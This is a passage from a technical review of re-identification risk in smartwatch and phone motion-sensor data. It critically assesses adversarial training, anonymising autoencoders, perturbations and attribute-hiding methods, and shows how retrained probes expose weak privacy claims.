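Activity data alone was still about 280 times more accurate than guessing. It probably captured people's routines, such as when they get up, travel to work and go to bed. Na and colleagues note that the recordings were in local time, which would make such patterns easy to match. When they reduced the activity data to a single total per day, the accuracy of using it alone fell to 0.23%, or about 11 of the 4,720 adults.

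Fine-grained readings can identify a person by how their body moves, while coarse readings collected over hours or days can identify them by how they live. A server that receives only a stream of activity labels from a watch, without any learned features, still has information about how the wearer lives.

### Testing on another day

*Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, a 2025 review, uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for linkage that does not reveal a name. It notes that the studies of wearables all reported high accuracy, even from small fragments of data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many studies train and test on data from the same day.

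Al-Naffakh, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world continuous smartwatch-based user authentication*, list 29 earlier studies that used only a smartwatch. In 17 of them, each person's data came from a single day. Most such studies are about unlocking a device, where the system must decide whether the wearer is the owner. Nineteen of the listed studies report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the owner. The median is 1% for the nine single-day studies and about 6% for the ten that used different days. This comparison is rough because the studies also differ in other ways.

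Experiments that test the same people both ways show a similar pattern. Muaaz and Mayrhofer, in *Accelerometer based Gait Recognition using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, recorded 35 people with a phone in a trouser pocket, in two sessions about 25 days apart. The equal error rate was 3.0% within a day and 14.4% across days. In *Unobtrusive Gait Recognition Using Smartwatches*, the best rate for the accelerometer rose from 0.13% to 0.69%, and for the gyroscope from 3.1% to 8.0%. In a group of 153 people whom Koffman and colleagues had studied earlier, the share correctly identified fell from 98% to 54% when at least a week separated the recordings. (Elsewhere in the same paper they give 93% and 41% for what seem to be the same tests.)

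Some of the decline comes from real changes in how people move, which can be caused by tiredness, mood, shoes, a heavy bag or a slope. An attacker can partly overcome this by collecting recordings from several days. *Biometrics gait system based on motion sensors embedded in a mobile phone* describes a small test with 13 people who each took part in three sessions. The F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 0.66 after training on the first day, 0.71 after training on the second and 0.90 after training on both. A company with months of a customer's recordings is therefore much better placed to identify them than someone with a recording of a single walk.

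This may also explain part of the difference between Saleheen and colleagues' 94% and Koffman and colleagues' much lower later-day scores. The employees' recordings covered ten weeks, and the attack could use an hour of walking instead of 45 seconds and chose among 226 people instead of thousands. Saleheen and colleagues do not say they kept whole days apart when they divided the data, so the network may have trained on other parts of a test day.

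Al-Naffakh and colleagues collected more than 1,000 hours of data from 60 people and reached equal error rates as low as 0.29% in the laboratory and 0.7% in everyday life. Error rates this low work very well for confirming that a watch is still on its owner's wrist, but much less well for finding a person in a database. At a false acceptance rate of 0.7%, one person's recording would wrongly match about 70 records out of 10,000.

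### The same watch, in the same place

Every accelerometer is slightly inaccurate. One watch might read 1.01 *g* when lying still and another 0.99 *g*. If each person always wears the same watch, a model can learn to recognise the watch and appear to recognise the person. Saleheen and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Bojinov and colleagues in which calibration errors alone identified 53% of devices, with nobody moving them.

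In *WristPrint*, each employee's data came from a single device, and the researchers leave the effect of changing devices to future work. Differences between devices could affect both of their measures, because an enrolled person's new recordings come from the same watch as the earlier ones, while a stranger's always come from a different watch. These differences might also contribute to the results for stationary people, whose signal consists largely of gravity and sensor noise.

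Testing on a later day does not solve this, since each of Koffman and colleagues' participants also wore one sensor all week. Their grid is sensitive to small calibration errors because 1 *g* lies on the border between two cells, so watches that read 0.99 *g* and 1.01 *g* when still fall into different cells. When the researchers replaced the walking data with random seconds from the whole week, the right person was still in the top 1% of candidates 12% of the time, against 1% by chance. Some of those seconds contain walking and other habits, so this does not prove that calibration played a part. But first-choice accuracy fell from 34% to 0.13%, which shows that most of the identifying information came from walking.

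Researchers could test whether a model has learned how people move or how their watches are calibrated by having people swap watches halfway through a study. A model that had learned movement would still identify each person after the swap, while one that had learned calibration would mistake them for the watch's previous wearer. The distinction matters for privacy mainly when someone replaces their watch. Until then, recognising the watch is as useful to an attacker as recognising the person. Afterwards, only the person's movement can link the old recordings to the new ones.

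Changes in device placement also make identification harder, especially with phones. For *Cross Pocket Gait Authentication using Mobile Phone Based Accelerometer Sensor*, Muaaz and Mayrhofer recorded 35 people with identical phones in the left and right trouser pockets. The system often failed to recognise someone when comparing recordings from opposite pockets, which the researchers suggest is because a person's two legs differ in strength. A watch stays in a more consistent position, as Al-Naffakh and colleagues point out, but people can still change wrists or loosen the strap.

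### What laboratory probes leave out

In most of the tests on learned features described earlier, a probe chose among 3 to 16 people. Studies with other sensors are often just as small. *PRI-Attack* (Alam, 2021) combined hand gestures with pulse and skin signals from groups of 5 to 28 people, and accuracy with breathing rate fell from about 72% in the smallest group to 67% in the largest. The groups came from different datasets, so group size may not explain the drop.

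Koffman and colleagues' results show the effect of list length more directly, because the recordings and the method stay the same. These are the median first-choice accuracies of their basic model with three minutes of walking:

| Candidates | Same days mixed | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 13,367 or 10,770 | 9.7% | 0.03% |

The share of people whose correct match ranked in the top 1% of candidates changed far less. On a later day, it was between 25% and 29% for every group size. The model narrows the list by about the same proportion each time, so more people remain on a longer list. If that held for a million customers, the top 1% would contain 10,000 people.

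The probe in the 2017 experiment on USC-HAD, which identified the wearer among 13 people 65.7% of the time, would therefore probably do much worse on a company's full customer list, and probably worse on another day or with a new watch. But it used only one window of 30 readings, less than a watch records in a minute. An attacker with an hour of features could average the probe's predictions over thousands of windows, as Saleheen and colleagues did with their network's predictions. For a short list of candidates, such as the members of a household or a small office, the single-window score may underestimate how reliably the features identify the wearer.

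## Training features to hide the wearer

A company that wants its server to recognise activities without being able to identify customers could try training the encoder to leave identity out of the features. Iwasawa and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper using adversarial training, which Edwards and Storkey had adapted to remove sensitive information from learned features in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). The method hid wearers well from a logistic regression probe, but a stronger probe still identified them in most windows.

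### How adversarial training works

The method trains the encoder and the activity classifier together with a third network, called the user classifier or adversary. This network receives the same features as the activity classifier and predicts who was wearing the sensor.

Let *L*ₐ be the activity loss from ordinary training and *L*ᵤ the equivalent loss for the adversary, based on the probability that it gives to the right wearer. The objective is

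min over encoder and activity classifier, max over adversary: average of [*L*ₐ − *λL*ᵤ]

Training the adversary lowers *L*ᵤ, so it gets better at identifying wearers. Training the encoder lowers *L*ₐ and raises *L*ᵤ, so the features become better for recognising activities and worse for identifying wearers. The number *λ* sets the weight of the second aim. With *λ* = 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder. Song and Shmatikov used the same objective for faces and text, with *γ* in place of *λ*.

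The two sides need opposite changes, so the training program updates them in turn. One round works like this:

1. The program draws a batch of windows, each labelled with an activity and a wearer, and the encoder computes their features.
2. The program holds the encoder fixed and adjusts the adversary to lower *L*ᵤ.
3. The program holds the adversary fixed and adjusts the encoder and the activity classifier to lower *L*ₐ − *λL*ᵤ.

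In the next round, the adversary has to adapt to the changed features.

Suppose the batch contains a window in which the second of three participants opens the fridge. In this made-up example, a small change to the encoder would make the activity slightly harder to recognise and the wearer much harder to identify:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to "open fridge" | 0.80 | 0.75 |
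| *L*ₐ | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Probability given to participant 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| *L*ᵤ | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| *L*ₐ − *λL*ᵤ with *λ* = 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| *L*ₐ − *λL*ᵤ with *λ* = 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

With *λ* = 0.5, the change lowers the objective, so training moves the encoder in that direction. With *λ* = 0.05, the lost activity accuracy outweighs the gain in privacy, so training moves the encoder the other way.

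Iwasawa and colleagues increased *λ* gradually during training. At first, the adversary can barely distinguish wearers, so its output provides little information about what the encoder should remove. A large *λ* at that stage could also prevent the encoder from learning to recognise activities.

After training, the company can discard the adversary. The watch runs only the encoder, so the protection needs no extra computation on the device.

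### The result with a simple probe

Iwasawa and colleagues again used logistic regression as the probe. Averaged over the two Opportunity tasks and USC-HAD, its accuracy fell from 0.798 without adversarial training to 0.398 with it. The average chance level for the three tasks is 0.248, so adversarial training removed about 73% of the probe's advantage over guessing.

The network recognised activities almost as well as before on Opportunity and slightly less well on USC-HAD. Iwasawa, Yairi and Matsuo (2017) also reported features that depended less on the wearer than those of an ordinary convolutional network in *User-Adversarial Neural Networks*, a Japanese journal article from the same year. They hoped such features would protect privacy and make activity recognition work better for new users.

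### Stronger probes

Iwasawa and colleagues also varied the adversary and tested the resulting features with a more flexible probe, a neural network with 800 hidden units. It identified the wearer with these accuracies:

| Adversary during training | Opportunity, gestures | USC-HAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.892 |
| Logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.731 |
| Deepest network they tried | 0.944 | 0.695 |
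| Chance level | 0.333 | 0.077 |

On Opportunity, training against logistic regression gave practically no protection from this probe. The probe got three windows in a thousand wrong, compared with two in a thousand for an unprotected network. Training against the deepest adversary raised the error rate to 56 in a thousand, which still left the probe with 92% of its advantage over guessing.

Adversarial training did more on USC-HAD, but even the deepest adversary removed only about a quarter of the advantage. The probe still identified the right person out of 13 more than two thirds of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression did with unprotected features (0.657). A recipient who switches to a better classifier can therefore more than cancel out the protection.

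In the table, logistic regression identified the wearer from the gesture network's unprotected features on Opportunity with an accuracy of 0.847, and the larger probe reached 0.998. The best-known figure from the 2017 paper therefore understates how much the features reveal about those three people, at least when the windows are divided as in that paper.

### Why beating one adversary is not enough

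Even a single feature can carry information about the wearer that logistic regression misses. Suppose its value is always 0 for wearer A, while for wearer B it is −1 in half the windows and +1 in the other half. As with the sine waves earlier, logistic regression learns a weight of zero and gives each wearer a probability of 50%. A network with two ReLU units can compute the feature's absolute value, which separates A and B perfectly.

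If logistic regression is the adversary, training cannot remove this difference. When the feature's weight is zero, changing the feature does not change the adversary's output, so *L*ᵤ does not push the encoder to move A and B closer together.

A more flexible adversary has fewer blind spots of this kind, but the encoder can still raise *L*ᵤ without hiding the wearer, by making the adversary confidently wrong. With three equally common wearers, an adversary that can't tell them apart gives each a probability of one third, so *L*ᵤ is ln 3, or 1.10. If the adversary instead gives the right wearer a probability of 0.01, *L*ᵤ is 4.6. The objective therefore rewards confident errors more than real anonymity, although the features may still separate the wearers as clearly as before. A new classifier would then only have to learn which group of features belongs to which wearer.

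Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo (2020) demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They used three clusters of points to represent three people and trained an encoder to make the clusters indistinguishable. The adversary's loss often rose above the level for guessing. Around the 40th step it became very large, while the loss of a freshly trained classifier with the same architecture stayed level or fell. The new classifier could therefore do better than the adversary without being stronger, simply by learning from the features as they were at that moment.

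In theory, adversarial training works if the adversary is always the best possible classifier for the current features. Its expected loss then equals *H*(*U*|*R*), the uncertainty about the wearer *U* that remains given the features *R*, which is highest only when the features contain no information about identity. With any weaker adversary, the expected loss is higher than the true uncertainty, so a company that relies on this loss will overestimate the wearer's privacy.

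Researchers have found the same gap in other fields. For text, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports that the adversary used in training had an accuracy of about 50%, while a newly trained attacker did substantially better. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that even a logistic regression trained afterwards recovered a considerable amount of the information that adversarial training was meant to suppress.

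### Several adversaries and a more stable objective

One response is to train against multiple adversaries. *Censoring Representations with Multiple-Adversaries over Random Subspaces*, from the same group as the 2017 experiment, uses an ensemble of adversaries that work on random parts of the feature vector, so one may detect identity information that another misses. The paper reports better anonymisation than earlier methods on three tasks, without much loss of usefulness. Its theoretical analysis suggests that an adversary's accuracy alone does not determine how well it works in training.

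In 2020, Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo changed the encoder's training objective. Their method keeps a running average of the adversary's output for each wearer and adjusts the encoder so that the output for one wearer's window resembles the average outputs for the other wearers.

For example, suppose the adversary's average output for A's windows is 70% A, 20% B and 10% C, and its output for one of B's windows is 10% A, 80% B and 10% C. The new loss falls as the output for B's window approaches the average for A's windows. Changing the features of B's window so that the adversary's output is nearly 100% C would satisfy the old objective, but the new loss would penalise it because the average for A's windows is only 10% C.

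On the artificial data, this method reached the theoretical maximum uncertainty within a few steps in every setting the researchers tried. Ordinary adversarial training came closer to that maximum when they updated the adversary eight times per encoder update instead of once, but it remained unstable.

They then tested both methods on Opportunity's gesture task and on USC-HAD, again using a new probe with 800 hidden units. They looked for the lowest user-classification accuracy that each method could reach while losing no more than one or three percentage points of activity accuracy. The Opportunity figures here are averages over the four choices of left-out participant:

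| Training method | Opportunity, 1 point | Opportunity, 3 points | USC-HAD, 1 point | USC-HAD, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Matching the adversary's outputs | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matching them within each activity | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On Opportunity, output matching lowered the probe's accuracy to within about 11 points of chance. On USC-HAD, it was hardly better than ordinary adversarial training when the limit on lost activity accuracy was one point, and far worse when the limit was three points. With the three-point limit, ordinary adversarial training reached 0.18, the lowest USC-HAD figure in the table.

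These scores probably make all the methods look safer than they are. The researchers checked each network 20 times during training and reported the lowest probe accuracy that met the limit on activity loss, which tends to select checks where the probe happened to do badly. The probe may also have had too little training, since it went through only 1,000 batches of 128 windows, or about one pass through the training data for USC-HAD.

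A comparison with the 2017 paper supports this suspicion. In that paper, a probe with the same number of hidden units identified wearers from unprotected USC-HAD features with 0.892 accuracy, compared with 0.683 in the 2020 paper. The unprotected 2020 network therefore appears slightly safer than the best-protected 2017 network, which scored 0.695. The encoders may differ somewhat, but less thorough training of the 2020 probe seems likelier to explain most of the gap.

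Output matching doesn't guarantee anonymity either. The adversary reduces 400 numbers to three percentages, so the features can differ between people even when the percentages match. Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo acknowledge that matching guarantees anonymity only if the features can be recovered from the adversary's output, which is not possible in general with so few percentages.

Adversarial training can still be useful. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) analyses a worst-case adversary, and in its experiments adversarial methods were effective against attribute inference and often gave the best balance between hiding the attribute and keeping accuracy. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026) reports that adversarial learning is still the dominant way to protect learned features in action recognition. One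 alternative is to separate the features into a part about the activity and parts about sensitive traits. *CFD-HAR* (2026) proposes this for wearables, with weights that set how strongly to remove each trait, so that one wearer could hide their age and another their body weight.

### What a sound test requires

A sound test trains new probes after the encoder is finished. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) recommends this for text and accepts a probe's failure as evidence that the information is gone only after such training. Because each failure is evidence about only one type of probe, the test should use several types. The 2017 results suggest including probes larger than the adversary, and the eye-tracking audit described earlier suggests including nearest neighbours. Each probe should train until its accuracy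 on separate windows stops improving, and the highest score among the probes is the one that matters for the wearer.

The probes must also be trained on protected features. *MIRAGE* (2026), which concerns recordings of joint movement, distinguishes attackers who apply a model trained on the original data from attackers who retrain on the protected data. The first kind is realistic if the protection method is secret or the attacker reuses an existing model. The maker of a watch is the second kind, because it has the encoder. The tests of *CLOAK* (2025), which alters the sensor data itself, also include two types of network trained from scratch on protected data.

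Low accuracy on single windows can hide a serious leak. Suppose a probe must choose among three people, and for Ana's windows it outputs "Ana" 40% of the time and each of the other names 30% of the time, which is close to guessing. If an attacker collects 1,000 one-second windows, about 17 minutes of movement, and the errors are independent, Ana's name will be the most frequent output more than 99.9% of the time. Combining windows would be less effective if the same errors recurred from window to window. Tests should therefore report accuracy both for single windows and for features combined over minutes and hours.

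The recordings should come from different days, as in any identity test, and preferably from more than one device. They should also include some people whose data was not used to train the encoder. In the 2017 and 2020 experiments, the probe identified people whose identities had been used to train the adversary. This is the easiest case for the protection because the encoder was trained to hide those particular people's habits, which will differ from customers' habits. In the Apple experiment on brain signals, protection learned from one group of people carried over only partly to another.

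Finally, the researcher has to use one set of windows and probes to choose *λ* and when to stop training, and another set to report results. Otherwise, the choice will favour an encoder that happens to defeat the probes used for the test.

### When the activity itself points to the wearer

Even training against a perfect adversary cannot remove all information about the wearer's identity from features that reveal the activity, if wearers divide their time differently between activities. Suppose wearer A spends half the time walking and half jogging, while wearer B only walks, and each supplies 100 windows. Someone who sees only the activity can guess A for all 50 jogging windows and B for all 150 walking windows. These guesses are right for every jogging window and 100 of the walking windows, or 75% of the total, without any information about how either person moves.

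Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, worked out the limit. Writing *Y* for the activity, the uncertainty about the wearer after seeing the features satisfies

*H*(*U*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*U*|*Y*) + *H*(*Y*|*R*)

If the features always reveal the activity, the last term is zero. Knowing the features then leaves no more uncertainty about the wearer than knowing the activity alone. A company that wants perfect anonymity from such an encoder must give up some activity accuracy.

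The researchers proposed stopping at that limit. In the example, each wearer contributes half of all windows, so ordinary adversarial training pushes the adversary towards a 50:50 prediction for every window. Their method instead sets the target for a walking window at one third A and two thirds B, which matches each wearer's actual share of the walking windows. The encoder can then keep information about the activity while removing the differences between how A and B walk.

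Akuzawa and colleagues tested their method on WISDM, which contains accelerometer data from 36 people doing six activities. Some less athletic participants had avoided jogging and climbing stairs, so activity and wearer were linked. For people not in the training data, an ordinary network recognised activities with 84.0% accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave 83.8%, and their method gave 84.4%. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods on this dataset. They reported only activity accuracy and did not test how well a probe could identify the wearers.

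### Adversaries for recognising new people's activities

Much of the later work on adversarial training with wearables, like Akuzawa and colleagues' method, aims to make activity recognition work for people who are not in the training data. *Adversarial Deep Feature Extraction Network for User Independent Human Activity Recognition* (Suh, Fortes Rey and Lukowicz, 2021) uses an adversary that tries to identify which training participant the features came from. It also adds a penalty on the distance between different people's features and a network that reconstructs the original window from the features.

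In the full version, the encoder also trained on unlabelled recordings of the new person. These are the activity accuracies with and without the main parts of the method:

| Task | No adversary | Adversary, no data from the new person | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, locomotion | 72.1% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
| Opportunity, gestures | 73.3% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| PAMAP2 | 81.9% | 83.5% | 85.7% |

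The middle column better represents a watch that has to work as soon as someone puts it on, and the gain there is between about 1.6 and 4 points. Using the new wearer's recordings adds as much as 2.7 points more. That step could also help privacy, since the adversary learns to identify the new wearer and the encoder learns to prevent it. But it would require retraining the encoder with each new wearer's recordings, either on the device or on a server that receives the raw signal.

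Suh and colleagues mention that adversarial training can reduce leakage of identity, but their results cover only activity recognition. An identity test would be useful because their reconstruction network pushes the encoder to keep information about the wearer that the adversary pushes it to remove. If the network could restore every window exactly, the features would contain as much information about the wearer as the raw signal. Real reconstructions are imperfect, but the better they are, the more identity information the features may retain.

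*Deep Adversarial Learning with Activity-Based User Discrimination Task for Human Activity Recognition* (Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and Martinez Mozos, 2024) keeps the reconstruction network but changes the adversary's task. The adversary receives two feature vectors from the same activity and predicts whether they come from the same person. This task always has two possible answers, whereas an adversary that identifies people needs one output for each participant. Comparing windows within one activity also avoids some of the conflict in the jogging example, because the adversary cannot use the choice of activity to tell people apart.

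They tried three adversaries in otherwise identical networks and tested activity recognition on people left out of training:

| Adversary's task | PAMAP2 | MHEALTH | REALDISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person | 82.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Same person or not, any activities | 81.3% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Same person or not, same activity | 87.0% | 92.3% | 97.1% |

The new task did best on two datasets and tied on the third. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the datasets have only 8 to 17 usable participants, and on PAMAP2 the standard deviation was more than ten points for every adversary.

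The group's 2026 paper, *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, compares the network before and after its adversarial stage. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 87.0% on PAMAP2, from 93.7% to 97.1% on REALDISP and from 91.2% to 92.3% on MHEALTH. The adversary may not account for all of the improvement, because the activity classifier had trained for 10 passes through the data before that stage, which added 150 more. A fair control would run the same 150 passes with the adversary switched off.

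Neither paper measures how well a probe can identify people. The 2026 paper comes closer, because it reports the Wasserstein distance between the features of training participants and those of the left-out person during the same activity. This distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. It fell clearly on PAMAP2 and REALDISP and slightly on MHEALTH, which suggests that people's features became more alike. But the distance also depends on their scale. If an encoder halved every number, the distance would halve too, and a probe trained on the new numbers could identify people as well as before.

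Both papers suggest that the method could ease privacy concerns, and the 2026 paper cites the 2017 experiment in support. That experiment gives limited support at best, since a stronger probe could still identify the wearer from its protected features. Another reason for caution is that Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues chose the weights in the new objective for activity accuracy. They gave reconstruction a weight of 0.7, activity recognition 0.2 and the adversary 0.1, though these numbers do not measure each loss's actual influence because the losses have different scales.

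The goals of better recognition and better privacy only partly overlap. Personal differences that the activity classifier ignores do not harm recognition, so a method judged by activity accuracy need not remove them. Yarici and colleagues' contrastive method has the same aim without an adversary, and it also leaves open whether such differences remain in the features. Privacy requires removing any difference that a probe could use to identify the wearer, even one that helps to recognise the activity.

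PAMAP2 has one left-handed participant, and every method that Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues tested recognised that person's activities much less well than other people's. They suggest that handedness may be the reason, because participants wore the wrist and leg sensors on their dominant side. When that person was left out of training, the adversary had data only from right-handed people, so adversarial training could not remove signs of handedness from the encoder's features. Those signs could also make a left-handed customer easy to identify.

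## Altering sensor data before it is shared

A watch can also protect its wearer by sending an altered signal instead of learned features. This signal has the same channels and number of readings as the original, so an app built for accelerometer and gyroscope data can still accept it. The aim is to let the recipient recognise the activity but not the wearer.

### The anonymising autoencoder

Much of the later work builds on *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization* (Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues, 2019), which alters sensor data with an autoencoder. The encoder compresses a window of data into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the window from that list. Autoencoders are ordinarily trained to copy the window exactly, but Malekzadeh and colleagues changed the loss so that the copy keeps information about the activity and loses information about the wearer.

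Their method uses three classifiers. One tries to identify the wearer from the encoder's short list, another tries to identify the wearer from the rebuilt window, and the last recognises the activity in the rebuilt window. As in the adversarial training described earlier, the program updates the classifiers and the autoencoder in turn. The autoencoder's loss is

*L* = *β*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *β*ₐ*L*ₐ + *β*ₔ*L*ₔ

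*L*ₐ is the usual activity loss, and *L*ₔ is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. The three weights *β* set the balance between privacy, activity recognition and faithful copying. The identity loss is

*L*ᵢ = −log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *m*)

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the right wearer and *m* is the highest probability it gives to anyone. The second term penalises confident wrong answers, which ordinary adversarial training rewards. With 24 wearers, the loss works out like this:

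| Classifier's output | *p* | *m* | *L*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.97 | 7.0 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| Same probability for everyone | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

So the autoencoder can't do well by consistently making Ana's walk look like Ben's.

Malekzadeh and colleagues recorded 24 people carrying a phone in a front trouser pocket, producing the dataset now known as MotionSense. They used four activities: walking, jogging, and going up and down stairs. The F1 score for recognising the activity was 92.5% with the original signal and 92.9% with the altered one. Accuracy in identifying the person fell from 96.2% to 7.0%, close to the chance level of 4.2%.

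But the researchers trained the activity classifier on altered windows before testing it on them, whereas they trained the identity classifier only on original windows. A company that receives altered data and can retrain one classifier can also retrain the other.

### Why a fixed attacker overstates protection

A fixed attacker is a classifier trained only on original signals. It can fail because the alteration has removed the information that identifies the wearer, or merely because the altered signals differ from its training data. If a watch turned every signal upside down, a fixed attacker might do no better than chance, even though the altered signals would contain all the original information.

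Malekzadeh and colleagues' results show how much better an attacker can do when trained on the altered data. As a comparison for their autoencoder, they reduced the signal from 50 readings a second to five. The fixed attacker identified the wearer in 13.5% of the reduced windows, while a network trained on reduced windows did so in more than 60%. They did not report results for a network trained on the autoencoder's output.

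The researchers ran a matching test that needs no training, comparing each person's altered data with everyone's original recordings. On average, the recordings of 6.6 other people matched the altered data more closely than the person's own did. Random ordering would put 11.5 people ahead, so the altered data still resembled its owner's movements, although the researchers considered the result good protection.

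In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of attacker using motion-capture recordings of 57 people walking. They altered the recordings in several ways, such as adding noise or keeping only the markers on the legs. The fixed attacker stayed at chance level against every method. Attackers trained on altered recordings did better against most of the methods, though the heaviest noise still gave almost perfect protection. With moderate noise, the best attacker was trained on a mixture of one quarter altered and three quarters original recordings, so an attacker trained only on altered recordings can be weaker than the best one available.

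*SEBA* (2024), a framework for testing methods of anonymising biometric data, assumes that the attacker knows which method a device uses and its settings, as the maker of a watch would.

### Perturbations aimed at a classifier

Another approach makes small changes chosen to mislead an identity classifier. Hasegawa and Fujino (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbation for Sensor Data Anonymization*, first trained such a classifier on original signals. Their program then alters a window *X* in 15 steps:

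*X*ₜ = *X*ₜ₋₁ + *α* sign(∇*J*(*X*ₜ₋₁, *y*))

*J* is the classifier's loss and *y* is the wearer's name. The gradient ∇*J* shows whether increasing or decreasing each reading would raise the loss, and each step changes every reading by *α* in that direction.

On datasets of 24, 10 and 30 people, identification fell from between 60% and 90% to near chance. This drop was partly by design, because the researchers chose the smallest *α* that reduced the identity score to chance or below. Activity recognition is the more informative result, and it stayed within 0.5% to 11% of its original level without retraining. On the 30-person dataset, a classifier of detailed activities scored 63.4% with the perturbed signals, compared with 1.8% with the output of an anonymising autoencoder.

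The protection failed when Hasegawa and Fujino let the attacker train on some perturbed signals labelled with the wearers' names. The attacker then identified people more easily than from the original signals.

Altering a window of sensor data cannot normally add information about the wearer, but here the program that alters it also receives the wearer's name. The program uses the name to choose the direction of the changes, so the altered data can reveal the name. For example, suppose that each window is a single number, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for wearer A and between −1 and 3 for wearer B. A classifier that answers "B" for every number above zero is right 75% of the time, and no classifier can do better. If the program adds 4 to all of A's numbers and subtracts 4 from all of B's, that classifier is always wrong, but one retrained on the altered numbers can answer "A" for every number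 above zero and always be right.

A shift of exactly 1 would have made A and B indistinguishable in this example. Real windows contain hundreds of readings, and small changes to many of them can cause one classifier to misidentify the wearer while leaving the two people's windows easy to tell apart. The method also needs an identity classifier trained on the wearer's recordings, so a new customer would have to supply some before getting any protection.

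An extended version changes the readings to make the activity easier to recognise. It raised most scores for activity and other attributes above 90%, but it needs the correct activity label, which a watch could send instead of the altered readings. Hasegawa and Fujino themselves describe the method as embedding label information in the data.

### Compressing the autoencoder's features

In *C-AAE*, Fujimoto, Nakamura and Arakawa (2025) found that the anonymising autoencoder protects people less when the data include sitting and standing, which the original test left out. With these activities added to MotionSense, the F1 score for identifying the wearer was 53.2% without protection and still 25.9% with the autoencoder.

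An added compression step replaces each number in the autoencoder's hidden features with its difference from a prediction based on earlier numbers, then rounds the difference. The rounding is coarser after large changes and finer when the signal is steady. For example, a difference of 0.23 becomes 0.2 with a rounding step of 0.1, but becomes zero with a step of 0.5, which might be used after a burst of movement. The rounding removes some personal quirks and cuts the amount of data by about 75%.

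On MotionSense, compression lowered the identity score to 7.3%, while the activity score was 87.4%, compared with 90.3% without protection. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested four attackers on PAMAP2, using sensors on the hand, chest and ankle of nine people. The chance level is 11.1%, and these are the F1 scores for identifying the wearer:

| Attacker | No protection | Autoencoder | Autoencoder and compression |
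|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.0% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| LightGBM (many small decision trees) | 71.7% | 46.0% | 32.3% |
| Random forest | 68.9% | 45.4% | 32.1% |
| Logistic regression | 55.8% | 24.0% | 19.3% |

The convolutional network was the best attacker on unprotected data but the worst on fully protected data, where testing with it alone would find half the leakage found with LightGBM. The other three attackers used hand-made features computed from each axis, such as the mean and standard deviation, while the network received only the overall strength of movement from each sensor.

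The researchers used cross-validation for those three attackers, which suggests that these were trained on protected data, but they do not make clear whether they retrained the network. In one test with two sensors, the network identified almost every window as the same person, as an attacker that was not retrained might do with unfamiliar data. With nine equally common people, this gives an average F1 score of only about 2%, so a score below 11.1% does not prove that the data are anonymous.

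Fujimoto and colleagues summarise the benefit of compression as a further drop of 10 to 15 points in the identity score. The drop reached 19 points in some tests, but with logistic regression and two sensors there was sometimes no drop. The score remained above chance for most combinations of sensors and attackers.

### Hiding chosen attributes

A wearer may care more about hiding a particular attribute than about being anonymous. *CLOAK* hides such an attribute with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model works on a compressed version of the sensor window. At each step, one network steers it towards data that show the right activity, and another steers it away from data that reveal the private attribute. Hiding a different attribute requires only a new version of the second network.

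On MotionSense, a fixed attacker's accuracy at inferring gender fell from 93.5% to 50.0%, while activity recognition hardly changed. In the paper's "re-identification" test, new networks train on altered data with the correct answers, but they infer gender rather than the wearer's identity. A convolutional network reached 54% and a transformer, a larger and more flexible network, reached 57%. MotionSense has 14 men and 10 women, so always answering "man" would score about 58% if everyone supplied equal data. The new networks therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about gender.

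This is good evidence that *CLOAK* hides gender, but an attacker may still be able to identify people without knowing their gender. In a group of 12 men and 12 women, for example, an attacker might narrow every recording down to one man and one woman. The attacker would learn nothing about gender but could name the right person half the time. *CLOAK* tested whether it hides identity only on speech, using recordings from 60 speakers. Identification fell almost to chance, but the attacker had trained only on original recordings, not altered ones.

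*CFD-HAR* lets the wearer hide any combination of height, weight, age and gender. With nothing hidden, the scores on MotionSense were 0.94 for activity and 0.79 for identity. Hiding only age lowered them to 0.88 and 0.19, and hiding all four attributes lowered them to 0.77 and 0.11. Hiding more attributes did not always lower the identity score further. It was 0.31 with weight and gender hidden, but 0.21 with only weight hidden and 0.24 with only gender hidden.

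The test infers identity from predicted attributes such as height, sex and age, so it does not show whether a classifier could recognise a person directly from how they move. The paper also reports no results for an attacker retrained on the filtered data.

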